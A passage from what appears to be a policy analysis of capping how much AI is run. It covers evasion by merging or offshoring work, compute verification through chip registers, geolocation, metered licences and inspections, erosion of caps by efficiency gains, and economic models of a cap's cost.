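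If the rule had no exemption, merging would be a better way to evade the limit than splitting. Suppose a software company has 10 employees and 990 digital workers, so AI does 99 percent of its work. It buys a cleaning company with 1,000 employees and no AI. AI now does 49.5 percent of the combined work, and the company meets a 50 percent limit without changing how any of the work is done. A regulator could prevent this by setting separate limits for programming and cleaning, but would then have to decide which occupation each task belonged to.

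The hardest evasion for one country to stop is buying the work from abroad. An insurer in a country with a limit could send its claims to a company in a country without one, where AI would process them. The AI share of the insurer's own work would fall, and so would the country's, even though fewer people were handling claims. To count the imported work, the government would need to know how the foreign company had done it, and a finished report or computer program may not show whether a person or an AI made it. Armed forces are less likely to send their planning abroad, but a rival army outside the agreement could automate its own. A national limit would hold best for work that has to happen in a particular place, such as unloading a ship or policing a city. Present AI threatens this work least, because much of it is partly physical.

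## How a limit on running AI could be checked, and how it wears away

Inspectors could check a limit on computing more easily than a limit on AI's share of work, because running AI takes chips and electricity, and the company that runs it usually keeps records of both. Keeping the limit effective is harder, because the same amount of computing does more work every year.

### What inspectors could count

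The number of instances is a poor unit for a limit, because it can rise without any increase in the work done. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 on requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Up to about 870 simultaneous requests, each extra request adds output, because the chips have spare arithmetic capacity while data moves in from memory. Beyond that point, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so an operator could go from 870 requests to 1,740 and only make each one slower, with no gain in total output. With 25,000 tokens of input, that point comes at about 130 requests.

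Epoch estimates that such a rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second in practice. That is enough to serve some 11,000 streams at 35 tokens a second each, which Epoch treats as the slowest speed users will accept. A regulator who counted streams could find anywhere from 130 to 11,000 on one rack.

Counting tokens comes closer to measuring the work AI does, and providers already count them for billing. But the rule would have to define which tokens count. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, very likely including input. If its requests had eight tokens of input for each token of output, only about 130 million of those were output, and including input makes the total nine times as large. Most large providers probably also have a small model draft the next few tokens and a large model check them, so the rule would have to cover whether rejected drafts count. A token from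 a small model also takes far less computing than one from a large model.

Counting arithmetic operations (FLOP) treats models of all sizes alike, but it requires a meter in the chip or a trustworthy log of its jobs. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, but their number shows how much AI an owner could run rather than how much the owner does run. Denain and colleagues assumed that chips run at 5 to 30 percent of peak speed, and an owner who went from the bottom of that range to the top would get six times as much computing from the same chips. Every data centre has electricity meters, but their readings don't distinguish AI from other computing.

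| Unit | Who could check it | How AI work can grow under a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | Operators, from their own software | Faster or more able instances |
| Tokens | Providers, from billing records | Models that do more with each token |
| FLOP | Regulators, from meters in chips or job logs | More efficient models |
| Chips (in H100-equivalents) | Manufacturers and inspectors | Busier chips, more efficient models |
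| Power | Electricity companies | Newer chips, busier chips, more efficient models |

Chips seem the best basis for a limit agreed between countries, because an inspector can count them without reading anybody's data. Records of tokens or operations could then show how heavily their owners were using them.

### Registering and locating chips

A register of AI chips would start at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think so few companies make these chips that inspectors could follow every new one from fabrication through testing and packaging to a data centre. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track.

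Chips already in use are harder to account for. Their owners would have to declare them, and others would have to look for any left undeclared. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. At OpenAI's 2025 efficiency, half a million H100s could run about 7 million digital workers, as many as OpenAI itself could run that year.

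Once a chip is on the register, somebody has to confirm that it stays where its owner says it is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Or the chip could prove roughly where it is by answering messages. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so

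$$\text{distance} \leq \frac{\text{speed of light} \times \text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

If a chip replies to a server within two milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometres of that server, and using several servers can narrow the area down. The method reveals only the chip's general location, which some governments might prefer to an on-site visit. But anyone who extracted the chip's key could use another device to reply from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better security first.

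Satellites can help find undeclared data centres, mainly by detecting their cooling equipment. They work reliably for facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s. A facility just below that size could support about 146,000 digital workers. Smaller facilities are also harder to find because they employ fewer people who might reveal them and look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as the amount of computing needed to break an agreement falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before other parts of the agreement.

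Hidden chips are less of a problem for a limit on total computing than for a ban on dangerous training. One hidden facility might be enough to train a forbidden model, but a country that hides 2 percent of its chips adds only about 2 percent to the AI work it can do. But a very deep cut, such as Buterin's, would make hidden chips far more valuable.

### Meters and renewable licences

Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include offline licensing, in which built-in software stops a chip from working without a current licence. A metered version could work like a prepaid electricity meter. The regulator signs a licence that states how many operations one particular chip may perform. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows until its owner loads another licence. The licence is a short file, so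 the chip needs no internet connection, and the regulator learns nothing about what the chip computes.

An H100 running at its peak speed for 30 days would perform about $5 \times 10^{21}$ 8-bit operations, or about $10^{21}$ at a more typical 20 percent of peak. A monthly licence for half the typical amount would halve the chip's work, and the regulator could raise or lower the figure each month. Buterin's weekly signatures would be cruder, since they leave every chip either on or off. A licence with only an expiry date would be weaker than a metered one, because the owner could run the chip harder until then.

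A meter on a chip can be trusted only if the chip is secure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that features inside chips would give inspectors the clearest view of how owners use them, but that the technical problems are unsolved and the security problems severe. Owners might have to replace insecure chips. Another possibility is to add a secure processor beside the chip, in a case that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

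### Records that providers already keep

Most customers use AI over the internet, so a regulator could also start with the companies that serve them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI while it runs. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. Two more could follow in two or three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of those the same rating.

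Ansari also assesses how well each mechanism would work against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of resources with four roles (developing, deploying, using or retraining a model). The table shows eight mechanisms that could help to count or limit how much AI people run. Its last three columns give the number of adversaries against which each mechanism is adequate, partly effective or inadequate, leaving out those to which it doesn't apply.

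| Mechanism | Commercial basis | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens for each request | now | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Counting reasoning and stored tokens separately | now | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Identifying customers and tracing requests | now | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Licensing access | now | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Limiting each customer's rate of use | now | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Running models in secure hardware that proves what it ran | 2–3 years | 2 | 6 | 1 |
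| Attaching a hardware certificate to each output | 5–10 years | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Metering energy for each request | speculative | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Rate limits come closest to a working scale cap. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed limits of 30,000 input tokens a minute for its lowest tier and up to 10 million for its highest numbered tier. At 25 input tokens per output token, 10 million a minute would support roughly 70 to 700 digital workers. Ansari points out that changing such quotas requires no new infrastructure and changes how much AI customers can run. But today's quotas apply to each customer, and a provider can always take on more customers. A government would have to limit each provider's total, then add up what each buyer gets from different providers, possibly under several names. It would also need accounts of the computing AI companies use themselves, such as the audited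 disclosures Dean and Larsen propose.

Under national limits, it can also be unclear which country's total a request counts towards, because a request may come from one country and go to a company based in a second, whose data centre is in a third. Providers' records usually show where a request entered the network and where the provider sent it, but they don't prove which chips processed it. Privacy law is also unsettled. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, though a regulator who only wanted totals would not need to see what anyone had written.

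No mechanism in the study is adequate against a well-resourced government that deploys AI itself. Seventeen are inadequate and three are partly effective: secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on an AI's use of tools, and rate limits. Most fail because a government can run models on its own chips, where no commercial provider measures or restricts anything. The partial rating for rate limits looks generous, because it assumes the government still needs commercial platforms to operate at scale. Provider records could therefore support a domestic limit on businesses, but a limit on armies would need inspectors with access to the chips.

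### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre could check how much work its chips had done. The operator would keep a job log like the one Dean and Larsen propose, and the inspectors would compare it with the hours available:

$$\text{unexplained chip-hours} = \text{chips} \times \text{hours} - \text{logged chip-hours}$$

Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the log accounts for 6.9 million, including idle time, the missing 300,000 would be enough to run about 400 chips all month. If those were H100s, they could support about 6,000 digital workers.

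The log could be false, so inspectors would rerun a random sample of the logged jobs on a separate cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart say such a cluster would be difficult for rival states to set up. Checking inference this way would also require storing customers' requests securely and accounting for small variations that can make a model answer the same request differently.

A limit on all computing would need less inspection than a ban on training. Inspectors would mainly have to know how many chips were running, and could check that the rest stayed off. A limit on inference alone would also require them to tell inference from training, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could do so reliably from power readings if a government was trying to hide the difference.

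Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for countries to check one another: security features in chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence work. A government that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The last three rely on people and could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Governments could probably evade the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

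These methods cover large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They chose this scope partly to keep governments out of smaller data centres and people's own computers. A company with many small sites is still covered if it controls enough chips in total, but thousands of separate small companies are not. A company with 1,000 H100s could run about 15,000 digital workers and stay well below the threshold.

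Baker and colleagues say it may be practical to start checking only at hundreds of thousands of chips, and 200,000 H100s could support nearly 3 million digital workers. Missing that many might be acceptable in an agreement to stop either of two large countries from outnumbering the other, but it would be a serious gap in a limit meant to slow the replacement of office workers. Security features in chips and taps on cables might reveal smaller uses. Power sensors probably wouldn't, because a small operation's power use could fall within their margin of error.

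### Why limits on links between chips leave inference free

Scher and Thiergart consider promising a technical control that lets a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but slows their connection to everything outside. This would hinder the training of large models, which usually spreads the work over many thousands of chips that repeatedly exchange updates to the model's parameters. It would do almost nothing to limit how much AI people run, because running a model mostly means sending text in and out, which a slow connection can handle.

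Training a model requires moving far more data than running one. At Epoch's rate of 400,000 output tokens a second, with eight times as much input, a rack running a model needs to move about 14 megabytes a second if each token takes four bytes. Over the same connection, one set of updates for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 19 hours, and training requires thousands of such exchanges. Newer training methods exchange much less data, so the limit is less secure than these figures suggest, but it would still be a considerable obstacle.

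The design deliberately lets text inference continue efficiently. A group of 128 H100s could support about 1,900 digital workers behind its slow connection, and an owner could install as many groups as it could buy. The slow links also wouldn't stop AI agents from working together, because the agents' messages are only text.

### How efficiency wears a limit away

Errors in counting chips matter less than changes in what each chip can do. If AI becomes about three times as efficient every year, overlooking a tenth of the world's chips has about the same effect as one month of efficiency gains.

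Earlier, 7 million digital workers became 3.2 billion in five years because computing grew 3.4-fold a year. That is a 454-fold increase, and it left out improvements in software. If chips grow by a factor $c$ each year and efficiency by a factor $e$, the time needed for the same increase is

$$t = \frac{\ln 454}{\ln c + \ln e}$$

If chips grow 3.4-fold a year and efficiency threefold, it takes about 2.6 years. If a cap stops computing from growing at all, efficiency alone takes about 5.6 years. So the strictest possible limit on the growth of computing would only slightly lengthen the original five years.

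The best current estimate is that better software makes inference close to three times more efficient each year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, between April 2024 and November 2025. For the most cost-effective models, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To separate the effect of better software from those of cheaper hardware and fiercer competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can host them, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their result as 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Averaging it with three estimates from AI training gives about 2.5-fold a year.

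| Efficiency gain per year | Years if chips grow 3.4-fold a year | Years if computing is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold (low end) | 3.7 | 14.2 |
| 2.5-fold (average of four estimates) | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 3.22-fold (best estimate for inference) | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 6.75-fold (high end) | 2.0 | 3.2 |

A freeze would thus gain about one to ten years compared with uncapped growth, with a central estimate of a little under three. As a rough cross-check, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites general improvements in algorithmic efficiency of two- to sixfold a year.

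The gains also vary with the difficulty of the work. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models with the highest scores on the science test and 1.7-fold for those with the lowest, though these figures also reflect cheaper hardware and competition. A fixed limit might therefore last much longer for simple work than for difficult work.

So far, companies have used much of the improvement in efficiency to make models more capable. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. If a capability cap kept a company from making its AI workers any better than a skilled human, the company would have more reason to use each gain in efficiency to run more of them.

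### Whether efficiency would keep improving under a cap

Past efficiency gains came while companies were adding both chips and researchers, so a cap might slow further gains. In one of the training estimates that Tadepalli uses, nearly all the progress from 2012 to 2023 came from changes that improve efficiency only in larger training runs. Without those changes, efficiency improved by only about 9 percent a year, and a 454-fold gain at that rate would take nearly 70 years. The estimate may not apply well to inference, but it shows how much efficiency gains could depend on continued growth in computing.

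Efficiency gains also depend on the number of researchers. Tadepalli estimates that AI laboratories have been increasing their research staff about 2.4-fold a year, and that each doubling of the total research done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. On that estimate, another 454-fold gain in efficiency would take roughly 300 times as much research as people have done so far. If laboratories stopped adding researchers and relied on people alone, progress would slow sharply.

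But they would probably use AI too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a separate feedback loop for inference efficiency, like the one Eth and Davidson model for AI software in general. The AI that companies run under a cap could therefore help wear the cap away.

Tadepalli's model suits this question because it holds chips and human researchers fixed. AI progress still accelerates in 49 percent of its simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are weak, and the model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, which a limit on all computing would also restrict.

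A government could also limit efficiency research directly. On the same model's central estimate, reducing the gain from each doubling of research by only 6 percent would prevent runaway progress. But efficiency would still improve, and the government would have to police ideas that fit in a short paper or a few files of code, which seems much harder than counting chips.

### A ceiling that falls each year

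A regulator could instead lower the limit each year to match the gain in efficiency. If $L_0$ is the first year's limit, the limit after $t$ years would be

$$L_t = \frac{L_0}{e^{\,t}}$$

where $e$ is again the yearly efficiency factor. At 3.22-fold a year, companies would have to cut their computing by 69 percent annually to keep the number of digital workers steady. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference in autumn 2025 would shrink to about 14,000 after three years and 1,400 after five.

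Setting the schedule for tightening the limit in advance could go badly wrong. Suppose the limit fell 3.22-fold every year for five years. Starting from 7 million, the number of digital workers would fall to about 175,000 if efficiency improved 1.54-fold a year, but grow to more than 280 million if it improved 6.75-fold a year. The regulator would therefore have to measure efficiency again each year, and companies would have a reason to hide their best methods. Prices for open-weight models would provide an outside check, with some delay.

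As the limit falls, it also covers smaller and smaller computers. If the computing needed for the same work falls 3.22-fold a year, then in a little over three years a facility of 10,000 H100s, about the size at which satellite searches start to miss facilities, could do the work of OpenAI's 2025 inference fleet. After five years, that work would need fewer than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues think inspectors could monitor.

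Home computers would eventually weaken the cap too. Suppose they did 1 percent of the world's AI work when the cap began, and the cap held work in data centres steady. If efficiency on home computers improved 3.22-fold a year, they would do as much as the data centres after about four years, even if nobody bought a new one. Many home computers have too little memory for large models, so the real change would probably be slower. But the regulator would still have to choose between letting AI use grow outside the limit and extending the limit to machines in people's houses.

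Open-weight models make a limit harder to enforce, because people can run them without a provider. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered the best value at low and mid-range prices, where a business looking for cheap labour would probably shop. Ansari notes that a model running on someone's own machine leaves no shared system to monitor, so any control would have to apply to the hardware. Some networks also split a single request among computers in several countries. A government could ban companies from publishing new models, but it couldn't recall files that people had already copied, and those models might keep getting cheaper to run.

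### The jump when a cap ends

AI use could rise faster after a limit on use ends than after a limit on chips ends. A limit on use lets companies hold idle chips and switch them all on at once when it ends, whereas a limit on chips leaves them with none in reserve, so they would need time to build or buy more.

Suppose a cap begins with 7 million digital workers and ends after three years, and efficiency improves 3.22-fold a year. If the rule lets companies keep buying chips, their chip stock grows 3.4-fold a year.

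| Rule during the three years | Digital workers on the last day | Digital workers the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of chips | 234 million | 234 million |
| Fixed use, companies keep buying chips | 234 million | 9.2 billion |
| Falling use, no new chips, old ones kept | 7 million | 234 million |
| Falling use, companies keep buying chips | 7 million | 9.2 billion |
| Falling use, owners scrap surplus chips | 7 million | 7 million |

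The figures of 9.2 billion are upper limits. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them, and few customers could find work for so many AI workers overnight. But a company that expected the cap to end soon would want chips ready, especially if it thought its competitors were stockpiling them. A cap with a known end date could therefore encourage the sudden shift it was meant to prevent.

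Metered licences would let a regulator end the cap gradually. If use stayed fixed while companies kept buying chips, they would have 39 times as many as they could use. Releasing those chips at a steady rate over two years would increase the number in use by about 17 percent a month, before counting new chips or better software. The world's inference capacity has been growing about 11 percent a month without a cap, so even a two-year release would be fast.

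A gradual exit also requires every government to keep to the schedule. A country that left early would get its whole increase in digital workers at once, while the others' chips were still switched off. If its stock of chips had stayed fixed while the permitted use fell, leaving after one year would give it about three times as many digital workers, and leaving after three years 33 times as many. A falling limit keeps the number of workers steady, but it makes leaving more tempting every year unless owners scrap the chips they no longer use.

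## What a binding limit would cost

A cap on how much AI is run costs little until people want to run more than it allows. After that, it costs the value of the work the additional AI would have done. Economists' estimates of that value differ enormously, mainly because they disagree about how much the tasks AI can't do would hold back the rest of the economy.

### A simple model

Economists often describe an economy's output $Y$ as the product of its capital $K$ (buildings, machines and so on) and its labour $L$, each raised to a power:

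$$Y = K^{0.4} L^{0.6}$$

Suppose capital stays fixed and AI can do any job. If there are as many digital workers as human ones, labour doubles and output rises by 52 percent. If a cap allows only one digital worker for every ten human ones, output rises by 5.9 percent. The cap leaves the economy 30 percent smaller than it would have been without it.

Now suppose that AI can do only half of the tasks, and that work on one half is a poor substitute for work on the other. Let $x_1$ be the amount of labour on AI's half, compared with its level before AI, and $x_2$ the same for the half that only people can do. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (a 10 percent rise in the relative price of one kind of work makes firms use only about 5 percent less of it, relative to the other), effective labour is

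$$L = \left(\frac{0.5}{x_1} + \frac{0.5}{x_2}\right)^{-1}$$

If digital workers double the labour on the half of the work that AI does, effective labour rises by a third and output by 19 percent. If a cap cuts the number of digital workers to a tenth, output rises by 2.8 percent, so the cap now lowers output by about 13 percent instead of 30. Even an unlimited number of digital workers would add only 52 percent, because the other half of the work would still get done at the old rate.

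These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If people can move freely from AI's half to the other half, the uncapped gain rises from 19 to 28 percent, and the gain from unlimited AI rises from 52 to 130 percent. The capped gain hardly changes. A cap therefore forgoes a larger gain when people can switch jobs easily.

In the model, some people also have good reason to want a cap. When AI can do every job, wages fall by 24 percent without the cap and by 4 percent with it. When AI can do half the tasks and nobody changes jobs, wages for those tasks fall by 60 percent without the cap and 11 percent with it, while wages for the other tasks rise by 58 percent without the cap and 8 percent with it. A programmer might therefore support a cap that made the country much poorer, and an electrician might oppose it. Over time, companies would build more capital and wages would recover at least partly.

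### Why published estimates differ so much

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published forecasts, includes one from an OECD paper that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth and one from an Epoch AI paper that it will add 30. If the OECD paper's forecast is right, even a strict cap would sacrifice little growth.

Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain why the gains could be small. They call tasks "weak links" when the economy can't do without them and other tasks can't easily replace them. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $s$ of GDP, and work on all other tasks stayed the same, output would multiply by

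$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so perfect automation of it would add 2 percent to output if $\sigma$ is 0.5. Automating half of all paid labour, or about a third of GDP, would add 50 percent. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would add only 18 percent (the formula gives nearly 19).

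Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the same kind of production function and get far larger gains. If $f$ is the fraction of tasks that AI can't do cheaply, output multiplies by

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that automating a third of tasks makes output 2.25 times as large, and automating nine-tenths makes it 100 times as large. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 1.5 times and 10 times. The results differ because Erdil and Besiroglu move all the people and machines that AI replaces onto the remaining tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti leave them out of the calculation. For a one-off gain like this, the cost of a cap therefore depends heavily on whether displaced workers, such as accountants, can help with remaining work, such as building houses or caring for the elderly.

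Both formulas assume unlimited AI on the automated tasks, which a scale cap would rule out. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added at most nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. By the same reasoning, a cap that let AI add at most a tenth to the labour and machines on each task would limit the gain in output to 10 percent.

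They also model growth over time. In an economy without any technical progress, output can still grow by more than 30 percent a year if people invest enough of it in building more AI workers, and if those workers are cheap enough:

$$\text{cost of one AI worker} \leq s_v^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

Here $s_v$ is the fraction of output that the economy saves and invests. If an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, $10^{15}$ FLOP a second, it costs about $15,000, and saving 20 percent of output is enough for growth that fast. If it needs ten times as much computing, such growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

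A fixed scale cap would stop this process, because nobody could turn new output into more AI workers. If the cap instead let the number of digital workers grow by 10 percent a year, output in this model could not keep growing faster than that.

### What a cap would do in larger models

Epoch AI built a fuller simulation, *GATE* (2025), in which a planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment, including investment in AI. In the simulation, more computing raises output by letting developers train models that do a larger share of tasks and run more digital workers on each task. A capability cap would limit the share of tasks AI could do, and a scale cap would limit the number of digital workers.

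The GATE model's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks AI can't yet do still limit growth. Even so, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Potlogea and Ho also ran a more pessimistic version, in which investors were unsure how far automation would go, AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. Growth in that version was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

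These results imply that a cap could become very expensive long before AI can do everything. But GATE fits the present badly. Its default settings give 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They also say they are unsure why the model's recommended AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, when actual investment was a small fraction of that. GATE leaves out robotics, the slow spread of new technology and the market power of AI companies, all of which might reduce the gains. It also leaves out AI's effect on general scientific progress, which might increase them.

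Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened. The estimate falls to 57 percent if they assume a much lower elasticity. Their paper is preliminary, and they measured which tasks companies had automated by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

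Freezing the set of automated tasks is most like an agreement that stops training, such as MIRI's. If Jones and Tonetti are right, such an agreement would probably cost more over several decades than a generous cap on the number of copies, because extra copies doing the same tasks soon add little.

In one simulation, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor objects in the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that automation will come sooner, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

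*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, covers only the period to 2030. It sets the elasticity at 0.5 and compares three scenarios without giving their likelihoods. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The last column of this table, calculated from the paper's growth figures, shows how much lower GDP in 2030 would be if a cap delayed AI's effects by one year.

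| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Growth in the year to 2030 | Unemployment | Cost of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 0.4% of GDP |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 3.3% of GDP |
| Extreme | +32.4% | 15.4% | 11.9% | 12.5% of GDP |

A delay would cost the most in the extreme scenario, where it would also prevent the most disruption. Owners of capital would bear most of the cost at first, because in that scenario their total income in 2030 is 81 percent higher than it would be without AI, while workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher. Office workers and professionals earn 11.5 percent less, and people in other jobs earn 34 percent more. In the longer run, standard models predict that wages will catch up as companies build more capital, so a permanent cap would eventually cost workers too.

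A cap that gives up a lot of economic output is also hard to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments and companies would have a huge incentive to break the rules if doing so could multiply output. They cite England, which tried to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers often got machines and workers out of the country between the 1780s and the 1840s, and England eventually repealed the bans as futile. But England was trying to keep an advantage over its rivals, whereas countries that had all agreed to a cap might have more reason to help enforce it.

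### The 2026 shortage

A cap would affect the economy well before anyone settled these arguments, because building data centres has become a large part of economic growth. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That was almost 40 percent of all growth, and more than investment in information technology contributed at the height of the dot-com boom.

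The estimate measures spending on AI, not the value of what AI produces. If a cap stopped construction, some of the workers, electricity and money would go to other projects, so the lasting loss would be smaller than one percentage point a year. The short-term loss could be larger if falling share prices or bad loans spread the damage.

In 2026 AI companies ran short of computing power, which gives some idea of how a limit would affect users. In late March, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic made allowances run out faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generator, as use of its coding agent grew.

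Epoch estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. If the two had been equal at the start of a year, supply would have met only a third of demand by the end, assuming prices and model sizes stayed the same. If each 1 percent rise in price reduced demand by about 1 percent, prices would have had to almost triple to close the gap. A cap that froze capacity at the start of the year would have left 90 percent of demand unmet by the end.

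Companies have mostly limited how much each person can use instead of raising prices. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI computing, told Scientific American that this gives everybody some access, but he expects prices to rise eventually. Epoch predicts that people will pay more for the largest models, mainly for valuable work such as programming, while everyday users switch to smaller ones. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Everyday users might not lose much, since small models have been catching up quickly with the previous year's best. But they would fall further behind people who could afford the largest models.

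AI companies kept doing research during the shortage instead of giving it up to serve customers. Heim cites reports that around 60 percent of their computing was still going to research and development. Under a limit on all computing, companies might likewise keep their research going and ration customers more strictly, unless a rule like the one AI Futures proposes also limited research.

The comparison with a cap is imperfect. Capacity still more than tripled each year, and everyone expected it to keep growing. Companies competing for scarce chips also pushed up the price of memory, which Heim expects to make smartphones more expensive. A legal limit on AI chips would instead push memory prices down, because AI companies would buy less memory.

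### When slower adoption is better

Growth models usually include the losses from a cap but not the harm it might prevent. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) includes both. In its model, companies in many sectors decide when to adopt a more productive technology that might turn out to be harmful, and society learns about the danger over time. It is best for companies to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later, but unregulated companies don't do this because other people bear part of the harm.

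They also find that the faster the new technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it, provided that the harm grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), adds the condition that the harm must be large.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a technology brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years if it is safe, but has a 10 percent chance of causing irreversible harm worth 200. Adopting it at once has an expected value of

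$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 200 = 70$$

If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is safe, the expected value of waiting is $0.9 \times 90 = 81$, which is 11 more than adopting it immediately. If the technology were twice as productive and twice as harmful, waiting would be better by 22. But if nobody learned anything during the year and everyone adopted the technology afterwards anyway, the expected value of waiting would be 61, which is 9 less than adopting it immediately.

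Whether a scale cap is worthwhile depends partly on what people can learn while it is in force. They could probably learn a lot about how often AI makes mistakes or whether it obeys its instructions. They might learn much less about mass unemployment or very large groups of agents, because those dangers appear only when people run AI on a large scale. People would learn more from a cap that rises in steps, with time to study the effects of each step, than from a fixed cap that is suddenly removed.

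*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links delay AI's benefits, because growth takes off only after machines have taken over nearly all of them. But an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system's computers, to do great damage. The dangers may therefore arrive before most of the benefits, in which case a temporary cap would give up relatively little in its early years. This argument supports limiting dangerous uses more than limiting the amount of AI, since a single capable system might be enough for such an attack.

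Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi make a case for slowing automation that doesn't depend on a risk of catastrophe. In *Inefficient Automation* (2022), displaced workers take time to move to new jobs and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Employers don't take this into account when they decide how fast to automate, so they automate too quickly. The government can then make the economy more efficient by slowing automation, even if it doesn't care about inequality.

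In the simple model, a given number of digital workers adds 28 percent to output if people can move to the tasks that AI can't do, but only 19 percent if they can't. A cap that gave people time to retrain would forgo some output early and might recover part of it later. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, the median answer implied that a worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with about three months for an ordinary job search.

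A government could also pay displaced workers generous benefits without slowing automation. That would be cheaper than a cap if the benefits reached the right people in time, but it would not address the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

### A cap or a tax

A government that wants less AI use could tax computing or tokens instead of limiting them. If it knew exactly how valuable AI was to its users, it could set a tax that led to the same amount of use as a cap, but in practice it would have to guess the right rate.

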